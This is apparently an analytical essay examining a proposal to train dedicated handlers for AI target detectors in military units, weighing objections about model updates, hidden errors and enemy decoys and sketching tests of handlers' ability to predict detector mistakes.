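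The handler would have to join while developers are still training the system. There the handler would learn what data they used, watch the system make mistakes, see how the developers corrected them, and try to trick or break it. After a mission, the handler would help technicians investigate failures and have a say in retraining. On this account, an army that buys a finished model and hands it to a soldier would skip the stage in which most of the useful familiarity develops.

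Wood points out several ways the comparison with dogs fails. A dog's mistake affects one place, but networked drones running the same model can all make the same mistake at once. Fear or excitement may mislead a dog, while an AI system may fail because of bad code, jamming or data that an enemy has poisoned. People can also become too attached to machines. Wood cites a soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a bomb-disposal robot. One remedy would be to keep the software separate from the vehicle, so that a handler who lost a drone would still have the AI he knows.

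The second premise has a weakness that Wood mentions only in a footnote. Dog owners often trust their animals more than an expert would, but they are not always better at predicting what the animals will do. He accepts that prediction needs some technical knowledge as well as familiarity. If familiarity raised a handler's trust without improving his predictions, it would make overtrust more likely. The proposal is a sketch, and no trial has yet shown that handlers of AI systems acquire the feel he describes.

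### Updates, hidden errors and enemies

A learned model can change between flights. In a test flight of the F-35, Lockheed Martin used a learned model to identify radio and radar emitters. Engineers then labelled new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. That speed is valuable when an enemy introduces a new radar, but it also means that a pilot may take off with a model that nobody has flown with before.

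Even an update that leaves average accuracy unchanged can make a handler's experience misleading. Suppose the old version labelled 90 out of 100 vehicles correctly and made most of its errors in woodland. The new version is just as accurate overall but makes most of its errors in snow. A handler who had learned to doubt the labels in woodland would still doubt them there, and might trust them too much in snow.

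Wood would reply that handlers take part in retraining, so they would know what had changed. This is reasonable when the engineers work beside the unit, as they did with the 18th Airborne Corps, but it doesn't help when a company sends the same update to every unit. Updates are not always a problem for trust, however. The Air Force is expanding and upgrading Auto GCAS, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), but pilots' experience should remain useful as long as the task, the timing and the manoeuvre stay the same.

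Hidden errors are a more serious objection, and Wood does not discuss them. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 vehicles and is wrong about 100 of them, giving 40 a false label and missing 60. The unit gets a close look at one in four of the falsely labelled vehicles and later runs into one in ten of those missed, so it discovers 16 of the 100 errors. A handler who learned only from these would put the error rate below 2 per cent when it is actually 10 per cent, and longer service would make him more confident in the wrong estimate.

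A defender of the proposal could answer that handlers learn about errors mainly in training, where someone knows what each picture shows. That is a good answer for the kinds of error that also occur in training, but people need to look deliberately for errors that appear only in the field.

The third objection is that enemies adapt. Someone who wants to fool a guard dog can't practise on a copy of it, but an army can test its nets and decoys on detectors similar to its opponent's, or watch which decoys the opponent shoots at. A trick that works on one drone may work on every drone with the same model. Wood wants handlers to attack their own systems first, which would expose the more obvious tricks and teach handlers how a deceived detector behaves. But they will find only the tricks they think of, and the enemy's engineers can keep developing others throughout the war.

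The objections show that a handler's experience loses value over time, at a rate that depends on the enemy and the update schedule. They don't show that an army should do without opaque detectors, because human analysts working without them also fall for the enemy's decoys, and they get tired.

### What the proposal would require of a unit

A unit that adopted the proposal would first need to test whether its handlers can predict the detector's errors. The trainer could show a handler 100 pictures and ask which ones the detector will get wrong, before revealing its labels. Suppose the detector gets 20 wrong, and the handler marks 25 pictures as doubtful, including 15 of those 20. The detector is then right on 70 of the 75 pictures he did not mark, or 93 per cent, compared with 80 per cent overall. His familiarity with the detector would help a commander decide which labels to trust. A handler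 who marked 25 pictures at random would catch about five of the errors, and the labels he left unmarked would be no more reliable than the detector's labels overall.

The pictures should come from the district where the unit will operate, and some should show the unit's own vehicles under nets or beside decoys. Handlers should also practise without the detector. Michael Brode, in a 2025 thesis that Air University summarises, recommends training with and without automation so that operators know when to override a system and can keep working if it fails.

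In the field, staff would have to look for hidden errors every week. They could send a drone or patrol to check a random sample of labelled objects, including ones the unit did not intend to strike. They should also search images in which the detector found nothing. If 2 per cent of these images contain a vehicle, a random sample of 200 has about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one. Searching all 200 at 30 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes.

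Every label should carry the version number of the model that produced it, and the unit should be able to return to the previous version after an update. Before handlers use a new version, they should run both versions on the same pictures and study the ones where the labels differ. This is faster than learning the new version from scratch, and it would let handlers see a shift from errors in woodland to errors in snow, which average accuracy conceals. Reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent would take about 200 pictures per version if each were tested on a separate sample, and usually fewer if both were tested on the same pictures.

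Banning updates during operations would keep the handlers' knowledge of the detector valid, but it would leave the detector vulnerable to new enemy decoys. A unit could instead accept an urgent update at once and require a second, independent source for every label until the handlers have tested the update. If the new version labelled 60 varied pictures without an error, the unit could be about 95 per cent confident that the version's error rate on similar pictures was below 5 per cent. If all 60 pictures were taken on one sunny afternoon, the unit could not draw that conclusion about pictures taken in fog.

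The handler would also need the authority and the time to stop a strike. Wood makes him responsible for what the system does, which is fair only if he can refuse to use it. At Maven's pace of 1,000 targets a day, an army would need many handlers, or would have to restrict the system to targets for which handlers had shown they could predict its errors.
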